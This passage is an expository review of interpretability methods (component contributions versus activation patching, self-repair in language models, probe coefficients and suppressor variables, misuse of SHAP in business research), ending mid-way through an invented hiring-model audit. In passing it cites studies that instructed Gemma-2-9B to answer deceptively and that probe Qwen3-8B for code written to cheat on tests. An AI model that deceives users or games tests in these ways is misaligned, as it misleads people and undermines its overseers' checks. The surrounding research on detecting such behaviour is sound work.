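Four of the six correlations are negative, including all three with a p-value below 0.05. The average is −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, so ranking components by contribution was at best useless for predicting their patching effects. The choice of correlation measure also matters. For ArmoRM's correctness pair, discussed in the first section, extreme components raised the Pearson correlation to 0.42. A researcher who reported only that number would have concluded that contributions predict effects fairly well.

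The sample is very small. The p-values treat the 64 components as independent observations, but the components are all parts of one network processing one pair of answers. The p-values also can't be used to judge whether another pair would give similar results. Computing time is a likely reason for the small sample. Patching all 64 components took about 30 minutes per pair, compared with 10 seconds for the contributions, so patching all 695 pairs in the study would have taken about two weeks per model.

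The two measurements also cover different parts of the text. Contributions come only from the last token, while patching replaces a component's output at every position up to the end of the shorter input. The tenth word of one answer can receive an activation from the tenth word of the other. Such mismatches may explain part of the 30.31 points, which is nearly five times the average score difference between better and worse answers on helpfulness (6.4 points). If the better answer is longer, the patch stops before its last token, so patching the last feed-forward network can't change the score, however large its contribution.

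### Direct and total effects

Even a perfectly matched comparison could produce a negative correlation. An early component can affect the score both directly and through a later component.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines three effects on such a diagram. The direct effect of the early component is the change in the score when we change that component's output but hold the later component at its original output. The total effect is the change in the score when we let the later component respond. The indirect effect is the effect that reaches the score only through the later component. A direct contribution measures the direct effect of setting a component to zero, while activation patching measures a total effect.

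Suppose component A outputs 2 in a direction that doesn't directly affect the score. Component B adds twice A's output to the score, C adds A's output, and D adds 1 regardless of A's output. The score is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7.

| Component | Direct contribution | Total effect of setting it to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 |

A has no direct contribution but the largest total effect, because B and C depend on it. Spearman's rho between the two measures is −0.2, although every step is linear and every number is exact. The contributions are correct as amounts added to the score, but they don't measure how much the score would fall without A.

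McGrath and colleagues found this pattern in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 prompts that asked for facts. Removing early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, whereas the effects of removing the last layers were almost entirely direct. We should therefore expect contributions to favour late components and patching to favour early ones. The reward-model results fit this expectation, although the exact correlations deserve little weight.

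### When later components compensate

*reward-lens* attributes the small patching effects of late components to redundancy, meaning that parallel paths can make up for a missing component. Later layers can't do this for the last feed-forward network, since only the rescaling and the score formula come after it. But researchers have often seen later layers compensate for earlier components in language models, which they call self-repair.

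Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as the change in the output minus the change in the component's own contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 logits to the right answer and removing it lowers that answer's logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3 logits. The measured effect of removing the head understates its normal contribution by 60 per cent.

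Part of this repair comes from the rescaling step. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the logit grow. Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and the scaling factor falls by about 2 per cent. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as only a rough indication. Reward models with the same rescaling step should show some of this repair even in their last layer.

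McGrath and colleagues found that other components also responded when they removed a middle attention layer. A later attention layer often contributed more, and late feed-forward networks that normally lowered the logit of the most likely token lowered it less. Together, these responses restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

The best-studied case is GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that three heads contribute 2.52 to a logit difference of 2.57, but removing all three lowers the difference by only 0.28. The combined contribution of eight known backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rises from −0.77 to 0.39, so about half of the compensation comes from the other heads. Some of these heads normally lower the logit difference. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the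 self-repair on this task to two heads that lower the logits of names the model is already predicting.

It is natural to think of a backup as a spare part that switches on after a failure. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of self-repair is instead a counterweight that is active all along. They varied the strength λ of an important signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and fitted each later component's contribution with a straight line:

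contribution = own + γλ.

Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. The component normally subtracts 2 points. When the signal is removed, it adds 1 point. This 3-point change looks like repair, but the component follows the same rule in both cases. In four language models, 68 of the 81 directions tested had a reliable slope, and 52 of the slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues had chosen these directions because they were connected to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold for other components.

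One of Gong and colleagues' experiments fits the counterweight account, although they describe the backups as dormant. They weakened the three main heads in steps of 25 per cent and measured the drop in logits from removing a backup at each step. The drop grew from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, in almost equal increments rather than a sudden jump.

Rushing and Nanda found that the share of a contribution offset by self-repair varied widely between tokens, even for the same head, and sometimes exceeded the whole contribution, so we can't correct for it by multiplying by a constant. The share also differs between models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared the effects of removing 0.5 logits of direct contribution from models of different sizes on the indirect-object task. In a model with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network restored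 about 0.55 logits, so the right name's lead grew slightly. In one with 12 billion parameters, the lead shrank by about 0.38 logits.

Rushing and Nanda expect rankings to be less affected than sizes. A few components are usually so much more important than the rest that even a large proportional error leaves them near the top, although borderline components may end up on the wrong side of a cut-off. The order within a shortlist is less reliable. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) patched all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small in both directions. When they copied clean activations into the corrupted run, one of the three main heads ranked first, with an effect of 2.58 logits. When they copied corrupted activations into the clean run, where other heads could compensate, the same head ranked 12th, with an effect of 0.29. Four backup heads ranked between 4th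 and 12th in the first direction and between 15th and 128th in the second. The two rankings correlated at 0.51 across all heads, and at only 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 Medium.

### Why single effects don't add up

Total effects don't generally add up to the effect of removing a group. In the example with four components, removing A costs 6 points and removing B costs 4, but removing both costs 6, because B adds nothing once A is gone. Backups cause the opposite error, since each component looks unimportant while the other is present. For two components,

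effect(A and B) = effect(A) + effect(B) + interaction(A, B),

and the interaction can have either sign. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that a larger group has a separate interaction term for every subset of two or more components. A group of 26 heads has about 67 million such terms, so measuring each head alone can't determine the joint effect.

Gong and colleagues' measurements show how large the discrepancy can be. Removing the three main heads and eight backups one at a time gives effects that add up to 0.67 logits. Removing all 11 together costs 1.30. The same measurements give four different answers to the question of how much of the model's 2.57-logit preference for the right name the three main heads account for:

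| Measurement of the three main heads | Logits | Share of 2.57 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of direct contributions | 2.52 | 98% |
| Sum of effects when removed one at a time | 0.30 | 12% |
| Effect when removed together | 0.28 | 11% |
| Additional effect when the eight backups are also removed | 1.00 | 39% |

If "account for" is not defined, one can defend saying that these heads account for 98 per cent of the behaviour or that they account for 11 per cent. The 39 per cent comes from subtracting the effect of removing only the backups (0.30) from the effect of removing all 11 heads.

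Replacing some of a model's heads can even have a larger effect than replacing all of them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the activations of the 26 heads in the known circuit for this task with activations from other prompts, which lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. By this measure, the circuit accounts for 129 per cent of the attention heads' effect. The heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact, so replacing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. When the circuit has already been replaced, they push the model towards the wrong name, so replacing them raises the difference by 1.08.

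Whether effects add up can also depend on the behaviour. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The effect of removing ten heads together was 0.96 times the sum of their separate effects for one kind of sycophancy, but 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum for two others.

A claim that a group of components accounts for 80 per cent of an effect can still be sound if researchers measure their combined effect. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), patching 17 attention heads together achieved 80 per cent of the effect of patching all 448. This doesn't mean that the other 431 heads would achieve only 20 per cent alone, or that removing the 17 would eliminate 80 per cent of the model's ability to add. The percentage also covers only the attention heads, and the feed-forward networks had more influence on the answer.

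A large joint effect also doesn't show that a group is dedicated to one task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used two attribution methods to find circuits of attention heads and feed-forward networks for six tasks in five models. With one method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With the other method, the average difference was 5.4 points. The circuits overlapped heavily because they shared many feed-forward networks.

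## Probe coefficients and the features a model uses

A linear probe has the same form as a reward model's scoring formula, w · h + b, but a researcher fits its weights after training ends, and the model never uses the result. Suppose she wants to know whether a language model represents when people were born. She records the activation vector a_j at the end of each of several thousand names and finds the weights w and constant b that minimise the sum of squared errors:

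Σ_j (w · a_j + b − year_j)².

This is ordinary least squares. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a statement is true, she would usually fit a logistic regression instead, which turns the weighted sum into a probability. In the birth-year probe, each coefficient is how many years the prediction changes when its activation rises by one unit and the others stay fixed.

A fitted probe invites claims about three different things:

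- **What the activations contain.** If the probe predicts well for new people, the activations contain information about birth years.
- **What the probe relies on.** The coefficients describe this directly.
- **What the model relies on.** To find out, the researcher has to change the activations and run the rest of the model.

Probe coefficients describe the probe, but it is easy to mistake them for a measure of which features the model uses. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) ranks neurons by the absolute size of their probe weights to find those most relevant to a linguistic property. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) found that the information neurons encode overlaps with the information the model uses, but that the two are not the same. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) similarly warn that a model that decodes brain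 recordings is not in general a model of how the brain processes information.

### A large coefficient without any signal

Coefficients can mislead even about which activations carry information. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two measurements, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d. Here s is the signal the researcher wants to recover, and d is a disturbance, such as a heartbeat in a brain recording. The weights (1, −1) recover s exactly, because x₁ − x₂ = s. The two coefficients are equally large, although x₂ contains no information about s. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because it improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another variable.

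Suppose s and d are independent, with means of 0 and variances of 1 and 4. Then x₁ alone explains only 20 per cent of the variance in s and x₂ alone explains none, but together they explain all of it.

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 1 | −1 |
| Covariance with s | 1 | 0 |
| Mean squared error after replacing the feature with 0 | 5 | 4 |

A suppressor can also get the largest coefficient, and so rank first. In Haufe and colleagues' second example, two experimental conditions differ on x₁ but not on x₂, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁. Its output correlates at 0.92 with the condition, compared with 0.83 for x₁ alone and almost zero for x₂ alone.

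### Turning coefficients into a pattern

To find where the signal appears, Haufe and colleagues multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the features:

pattern = Σ_x w / Var(w · x).

Each entry is the covariance of one feature with the probe's output, divided by the variance of that output. In the first example, x₁ has a variance of 5, x₂ has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix gives

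(5 × 1 − 4 × 1, 4 × 1 − 4 × 1) = (1, 0).

The output has a variance of 1, so the division changes nothing. The pattern correctly places the signal in x₁ alone.

Haufe and colleagues also simulated 100 datasets, each with 64 channels and a known true pattern. The weights of an unregularised classifier had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern, while the patterns they calculated from the weights reached 0.96 to 0.99. Every set of weights they tested was large in one corner of the grid that contained no signal. The weights in that corner barely changed between datasets, so a significance test would have confirmed that they differed from zero, which shows that a stable coefficient is not evidence of signal.

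The entries of a pattern show how strongly the decoded signal appears in each feature, and with which sign. If the features share a unit, both the order and the size of the entries are meaningful as measures of signal strength. But any noise left in the probe's output will also appear in the pattern. If two signals are correlated, features that carry either of them get non-zero entries.

With ordinary least squares, the pattern is also proportional to each feature's covariance with the target. The researcher could therefore calculate it from the activations and birth years without fitting a probe. The pattern contains no information about what the model's later layers do with the activations.

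### Units, penalties and duplicate neurons

Dividing x₂ by 10, as if converting millimetres to centimetres, changes its coefficient from −1 to −10. The two features' coefficients were equal in size, but the suppressor's is now ten times as large as x₁'s, although the probe's predictions are the same. Multiplying x₂ by 10 instead would change its coefficient to −0.1, making x₁'s ten times as large.

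Neurons have no natural unit. In many networks, halving a neuron's output and doubling the weights that multiply it in the next layer would leave every prediction unchanged, but the probe's coefficient for that neuron would double. A common remedy is to standardise the features by dividing each by its standard deviation before fitting. The coefficients then become 2.24 for x₁ and −2 for x₂, whatever the original units, and measure how much the probe's output changes when each feature changes by one standard deviation. Standardising doesn't remove the suppressor, x₂, whose coefficient is still 89 per cent as large as that of x₁, ignoring sign.

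Most researchers also regularise their probes, which means penalising large weights. Ridge regression adds λ Σ w_i² to the sum of squared errors. With n samples, the ridge weights in the suppressor example have the ratio

|w₁| / |w₂| = (4 + λ/n) / 4.

The ratio is 1 without a penalty, 2 when λ/n is 4, and 10 when λ/n is 36. If a researcher reports that x₁ matters twice as much as x₂, the factor of two is therefore a result of her choice of λ. As λ grows, the weights approach the direction of the pattern, (1, 0), but the probe gets worse. At a ratio of 2, its output shares only half its variance with s.

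Haufe and colleagues warn against relying on penalties to make weights interpretable. In their simulation, the weights' correlation with the true pattern rose from 0.44 to 0.76 with a ridge penalty and to 0.65 with a lasso. Both were well below the accuracy of the estimated patterns. The signal a lasso extracts may also be present in many features whose weights are zero.

Correlated neurons also make probe coefficients harder to interpret. If two neurons are exact copies, coefficients of 3 and 3, 6 and 0, or 10 and −4 all give the same predictions. Of these pairs, ridge regression penalizes 3 and 3 the least, while a lasso penalizes 3 and 3 the same as 6 and 0.

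In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) fitted a logistic-regression probe for true-or-false answers to the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model with 9 billion parameters, and listed the 30 features with the largest weights. With light regularisation, about 23 of the unregularised probe's top 30 features stayed on the list. With stronger settings, about 18 and then only 4 stayed, yet training accuracy never fell below 98 per cent. Even a top-k reading therefore depended on the regularisation strength, which would have been hard to choose from accuracy alone.

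### Attribution methods that credit suppressors

Other attribution methods have the same difficulty with suppressors. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the scores that popular methods give in a two-feature problem where only x₁ is related to the target. The noise in the features has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c. The best linear classifier has weights in the ratio

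w₂ / w₁ = −c s₁ / s₂,

which depends only on the noise. With a correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the suppressor's weight is slightly larger than that of x₁.

Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, and marginal and conditional SHAP values give the suppressor a non-zero score. Deletion tests and permutation importance, which shuffles a feature and measures the loss of accuracy, do too. Haufe and colleagues' pattern gives it a score of zero. So does FIRM, which measures how much the average output varies with a feature when the other features vary with it as they do in the data. Wilming and colleagues note that keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't generally solve the problem, because the suppressor can rank first.

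*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) tested attribution methods on linear classifiers trained on 100 datasets of 8-by-8-pixel images. The two left-hand corners contained a signal related to the class, and the two upper corners contained a disturbance. The paper used AUROC to measure how well each method's scores separated pixels related to the class from unrelated ones. Even when the classifiers were almost perfect, LIME and permutation importance had an AUROC of only about 0.6. SHAP did moderately well, and patterns and FIRM were close to 1. Permutation importance gave the lower left corner, with only signal, much less credit than the upper right, with only the disturbance. Since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, the low values show errors in the ranking as well as in the sizes.

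Non-linear models can have suppressors too. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives an example with three features, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and a target that depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The ideal model computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), whose gradient with respect to x₃ is usually not zero. In a simulation, gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP all gave x₃ substantial scores. The paper's method, which calculates a pattern from a linear approximation near each input, gave x₃ almost no attribution. It uses the approximation's output instead of the true labels, because a pattern calculated from the labels would describe the task rather than the model.

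### What "important" means

One reply is that these methods are right to give the suppressor a nonzero score, because the predictor uses it. In the first example, replacing x₂ with its average raises the mean squared error from 0 to 4. An engineer would want to know that predictions will fail if the sensor for x₂ breaks, and a score of zero would not show this.

The dispute is therefore largely about what "important" means. The benchmark paper itself distinguishes features that influence a model's decision from features statistically related to the target. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that people who use attributions usually need to know about the statistical relation, for example to find out what is associated with a disease.

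Suppose a blood marker indicates a disease that is unrelated to sex, but the marker's normal level is 2 units higher in women. A good model subtracts 2 from the marker for women, so that healthy men and healthy women get the same average risk score. Changing only the recorded sex from male to female then lowers a patient's score by 2, which means sex has an intervention effect even though it is unrelated to the disease. If an auditor saw the coefficient and had the sex field deleted, healthy women would score 2 units higher on average than healthy men.

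Increasing the disturbance d by 1 in the world raises both x₁ and x₂, so the output x₁ − x₂ stays the same. But increasing x₂ alone by 1 lowers the output by 1. Attribution scores are usually meant to measure the effect of editing one input, and for that purpose crediting the suppressor is correct. To support a claim about disease or discrimination, the auditor also needs to know how the inputs vary together.

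The reply doesn't justify treating probe coefficients as evidence about a language model, because the predictor in that case is the probe, which the researcher added. The probe may use x₂ to cancel noise even if the language model ignores x₂.

### Accurate probes that point the wrong way

*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) tests whether probes find directions that the model uses. It compares three ways of choosing a direction in activation space: ordinary least squares, ridge regression, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which fits the direction to the results of interventions instead of to decoding accuracy.

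One of Emneby and colleagues' models was a four-layer transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. An ideal observer predicts the next symbol from the probability of each hidden state, so the correct output for any set of probabilities is known exactly. They fitted probes for these probabilities using every possible sequence of one to eight symbols. They then shifted the activations along the probes' directions and checked whether the model's predictions changed as they should.

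The other model was Llama-2-7B, with 8,000 prompts about people born between 1900 and 1999. In layer 8, Emneby and colleagues replaced one person's activation along the chosen direction with another person's. If the model uses that direction for birth years, its predicted decade should move to the second person's decade. The intervention error is the mean squared difference between the model's prediction and the correct result, in squared decades for Llama.

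| Model and method | Decoding error | Intervention error | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy, least squares | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Toy, ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Toy, DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama, least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Llama, ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama, DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

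In both models, the least squares probe decoded best but steered worst. On Llama, its intervention error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe roughly halved that error but still typically missed by about 2.7 decades.

The explanation resembles the problem with units. If we describe the activations by their principal components, which are uncorrelated with each other, the weight on each component is

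w = cov / (σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the component's covariance with the target and σ² is its variance. A component unrelated to the target still has a small covariance by chance, typically σσ_f/√n, where σ_f is the target's standard deviation. Without a penalty, dividing this by a tiny σ² gives a large weight.

With 8,000 samples, a target with a standard deviation of 1 and no penalty, an irrelevant component with a standard deviation of 0.01 typically gets a weight of about 1.1. A relevant component with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target gets only 0.25. With a penalty of λ = 10,000, the value chosen for Llama, the relevant component gets 0.19 and the irrelevant one about 0.0001. Multiplying each unpenalised weight by its component's standard deviation would also rank the relevant component higher, at 0.5 compared with 0.011.

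Testing the probe on new data doesn't reliably reveal the problem. It did on Llama, where the least-squares error rose from 0.05 on the fitted prompts to 0.38 on new ones, while the ridge error stayed near 0.28. On the toy model, least squares still decoded new sequences about ten times as accurately as ridge, but steering with it had almost no effect. A single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5 per cent of the least-squares probe's squared weight. A variance that small may be little more than rounding error, so the toy result is an extreme case.

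Emneby and colleagues also checked whether components that have no effect alone might have one together. They used DAS to search all combinations of the 100 components that the least-squares probe on Llama weighted most heavily, and found no direction that affected the output. The ridge probe mostly ignored the component with the largest variance (25,570), so it was not simply choosing the directions that vary most.

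Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty λ by its intervention error on the same data they used to report the results, which gave the ridge probes an advantage. Steering got worse again when the penalty was too large, so a researcher without intervention data wouldn't know how large to make it. The theory doesn't extend to logistic probes, and the experiments cover one large model and one property. They also compare whole directions, so they don't show whether the order of the coefficients within a good ridge probe matches the order of the effects.

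### Heavily weighted features and the model's answers

Tiwari and colleagues tested individual features. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true. For the main experiment they used a truth probe without an adjustable penalty, which separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They then split the activations in layer 20 into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates an activation vector h as a sum of fixed directions d_i, each multiplied by a feature activation f_i. Most of the f_i are zero for any one input. The probe's output is then approximately

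w · h ≈ Σ_i f_i (w · d_i),

so w · d_i acts as the probe's coefficient for feature i.

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by the absolute size of their probe coefficients and, separately, by the average absolute gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of only 0.10. They shared two of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. This overlap is small, but far more than the 0.02 and 2.4 features expected by chance.

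They then removed features by subtracting f_i d_i from the activations and counted how often the model's answer changed. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13 per cent of answers, and removing 54 changed 27 per cent. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6 per cent, and removing random features changed about 1 per cent. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time.

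The gap was smaller when they ranked the features on half the statements and removed them on the other half: 12.2 per cent for shared features, 8.5 per cent for probe-only features and 1.0 per cent for random ones. A large probe coefficient is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a feature.

In a further comparison, every set had 16 features:

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's output |
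|---|---|---|
| Chosen by coefficient and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Largest probe coefficients | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The most effective set was chosen using both the probe's coefficients and how active each feature was. A feature with a coefficient of 2 and an activation of 0.1 adds only 0.2 to the probe's output, while one with a coefficient of 0.5 and an activation of 4 adds 2. Only three of the 16 features in this set were also among the 16 with the largest coefficients. Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18.1 per cent of answers, hardly more than removing these 16 features. So the probe had found a direction that the model uses, but the raw coefficients were a poor guide to which features accounted for its effect.

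Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the shared set works because its features are both active and aligned with the probe. This explanation isn't well supported, since neither ranking takes activation into account and the gradient ranking was almost unrelated to activation (a correlation of 0.07).

Removing more features didn't always change more answers. Removing shared features in order of importance changed up to 31 per cent of answers at 96 features but only 10 per cent at 126, because the last ones pushed the answer the other way. Ranking by absolute size had mixed features with opposite effects. The changes also didn't make the model more honest. In one test of 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent.

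The method failed on a second probe, which uses the activations of the model Qwen3-8B to detect code written to cheat on tests. The sparse autoencoder preserved only 26 per cent of that probe's output. Removing the top-ranked features changed about a third of the probe's predictions on the autoencoder's approximation of the activations, but almost none on the real activations. A ranking of such features can therefore describe the approximation instead of the probe.

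### Using the order or the size of coefficients

A linear probe's coefficient is exactly the amount by which the probe's own output changes when a neuron's activation rises by one and the others stay fixed. If the coefficient is 3, raising the activation by 2 raises the output by 6. To compare neurons, researchers should multiply each coefficient by the standard deviation of the neuron's activation, or by its typical activation if zero means that the feature is absent. They should also refit the probe with several penalties and on different samples, and report only the parts of the ranking that stay the same across these fits.

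A researcher making claims about where the activations carry a signal should use the pattern rather than the raw coefficients. The two give the same order only in special cases, such as when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances.

Neither the order nor the size of a probe's coefficients is enough to support claims about the model. The order can help a researcher choose which features to remove first, preferably after weighting each coefficient by activation. Before ranking individual features, she should test the probe's whole direction by shifting or removing it. If the model's output doesn't change as expected, as with the least-squares probe on Llama, there is no reason to expect the largest coefficients to identify the features the model uses.

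## Published findings that treat attribution size as strength of influence

People who never run an intervention on a model, such as managers, auditors and job applicants, also see attribution scores. Some researchers use the scores as evidence about the world outside the model. Suppose a marketing researcher trains a model to predict which customers will leave, finds that complaints have the largest SHAP values, and concludes that complaints drive customers away. This conclusion requires two inferences, one from the scores to how the model works and another from the model to how customers behave, and SHAP values can support only the first.

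### Claims about the world in business research

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024, since updated), Wang, Ragodos and colleagues examined how common the second step is in 181 papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME. They searched Web of Science for business papers published between 2017 and January 2026, added working papers, and screened the results by hand until they had 150. A separate search of three lists of leading journals found 56, some of which were already among the 150. Because they stopped at a fixed number instead of drawing a random sample, the percentages may not hold for the whole field.

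Human coders and a language model, GPT-5.2, labelled each paper, and the researchers re-examined the cases where they disagreed. The coding rules were strict in one way and lenient in another. Even the claim that a feature "is associated with" a real outcome could count as misuse, because SHAP describes only predictions. But the language model's labels counted as misuse only if the paper also drew managerial recommendations from the scores, never limited its claims to the model, and received a high severity rating. (The appendix requires a severity of 4 on a scale that ends at 3, presumably by mistake.)

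Wang and colleagues found that 97.8 per cent of the papers interpreted the scores as the strength of a feature's influence, and 75.4 per cent interpreted them as the direction of that influence. They classed 42.5 per cent of the papers as making unsupported claims about the world. That share was 16.1 per cent in the leading journals, which implies about 54 per cent in the other 125 papers. The 97.8 per cent includes papers that only ranked features by their average absolute SHAP value, so it isn't an error rate.

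Wang and colleagues then tested how often such claims would be correct. They simulated 81 datasets with 10 to 30 features and a known formula for the outcome, and trained an accurate model on each. To test direction, they changed one feature and checked whether its SHAP value and the true outcome moved the same way. They tested strength by calculating Spearman's correlation between two rankings of the features by average absolute SHAP value, one for the trained model and one for the true formula.

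For each dataset, Wang and colleagues compared ten models whose accuracies were within 3 percentage points of each other. Both kinds of agreement were high on average, but in the worst datasets the correlation for strength fell to about 0.5, even when accuracy was high. In one dataset with 20 features, the same feature ranked first in one model and eleventh in another.

A researcher with real data doesn't know the true formula, but can check whether equally accurate models agree on the ranking. Across the simulated datasets, this agreement correlated at 0.79 with how well SHAP recovered the true ranking, while agreement between the models' predictions correlated at only 0.09. Agreement on the ranking was a weaker guide to direction, with a correlation of 0.33. The main text reports that averaging the scores over the ten models improved SHAP's direction, but the appendix reports that averaging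 made it worse, so it is less clear whether averaging helps.

These tests favor SHAP. They define a feature's true strength by applying SHAP to the true formula, so they can't detect errors that come from SHAP itself. Each dataset also has only one pair of deliberately correlated features, while real business data often have many. The test of strength uses only ranks, so it can't support claims about ratios.

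Wang and colleagues recommend using SHAP and LIME to propose hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with other methods. They cite a study of restaurant survival that used SHAP to find promising features and then estimated their effects with causal forests, a method designed for causal questions.

### How readers use the scores

Readers can also misinterpret scores that describe the model correctly. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) asked 46 people with technical backgrounds to study explanations of a model that sorted homes into three price classes. They gave SHAP plots to 22 people and LIME plots to 24, and hid the names of the five features so that nobody could rely on knowledge of housing.

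The SHAP plots showed long bars even when every feature contributed little, because the scale changed from one plot to the next. Eight of the 22 SHAP users said they had misread the plots because of this. Jalali and colleagues recommend fixed scales, which would also solve the similar problem with rescaled heatmaps. The evidence comes from interviews rather than a comparison of fixed and changing scales, so it doesn't show how much a fixed scale would help.

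People may also ignore a score that is exactly right. *Outcome-Explorer* (Hoque and Mueller, 2021) reports a study in which 18 people without machine-learning expertise changed a model's inputs to reach a target, such as lowering a predicted house price from 35,000 to 25,000 dollars, with as few changes as possible. Each participant used SHAP charts for one task and, for another, a diagram of how the variables affect each other.

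Participants using SHAP made an average of 12.74 changes, of which 5.68 were to inputs that had no effect. Those using the diagram, which Hoque and Mueller had designed, made 10.21 changes, of which 3.00 were to such inputs. The SHAP charts correctly gave these inputs zero importance, but participants suspected the inputs might matter later or through other variables. Their suspicion was reasonable because, in these models, an input that works only through a second variable stops mattering once the user sets that variable directly, and users can't tell this from a score of zero.

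A third mistake is to treat a score as advice. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, give the example of a reader who understands which features contributed most to a prediction but wrongly infers that raising a feature with a negative score would improve the outcome. They interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants generally understood what an explanation showed, but often relied on their own assumptions when they wanted information it didn't contain. For example, they judged a feature's importance from a curve of how the prediction changes as that feature varies. Access to more explanations through a dashboard or chatbot didn't reliably correct such mistakes. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that first states what an explanation can't show and then offers one that answers the user's question.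 In an online study with 316 participants, it significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions.

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) tested whether SHAP values help people make better decisions. They asked 102 students to judge whether a model had correctly predicted that certain people had high incomes. The students saw each of ten cases first without SHAP values and then with them. Their accuracy was 59 per cent without SHAP values and 61 per cent with them, and a statistical test ruled out a difference of 5 percentage points or more.

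In a second experiment, 57 participants judged predictions about school pupils' mathematics results. SHAP values again made no significant difference, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a sizeable effect. They did change what participants wrote about. For one pupil, the number of absences had a SHAP value of 0.08, among the largest in the data. Absences were mentioned by 11 of the 29 people who saw this value and 2 of the 20 who didn't. But people were also more likely to mention paid mathematics classes if they saw the SHAP value (4 of 16, compared with 1 of 28), even though it was only −0.01. A feature may therefore draw attention just by appearing in the chart, whatever the size of its SHAP value.

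Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. For each case, participants saw either no explanation or one of eight versions of Shapley values, which differed in what replaced an absent feature. No version made their decisions more accurate, but the explanations consistently made them more confident. This added confidence may make analysts less likely to check a doubtful case.

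None of these experiments compared the scores with a plain list of features in order of importance, so we don't know whether hiding the sizes would lead to better decisions.

### An invented audit of a hiring model

Suppose a model rates job applicants and invites those with at least 65 points to an interview. Everyone starts with 50 points, and the model then applies these rules:

- Each mark on a skills test between 65 and 80 adds 0.4 points. Marks above 80 add nothing.
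- A degree or a professional certificate adds 10 points, but having both adds no more than having one.
- A woman gains 4 points if she has no career gap and loses 4 if she has one. A career gap doesn't affect a man's rating.

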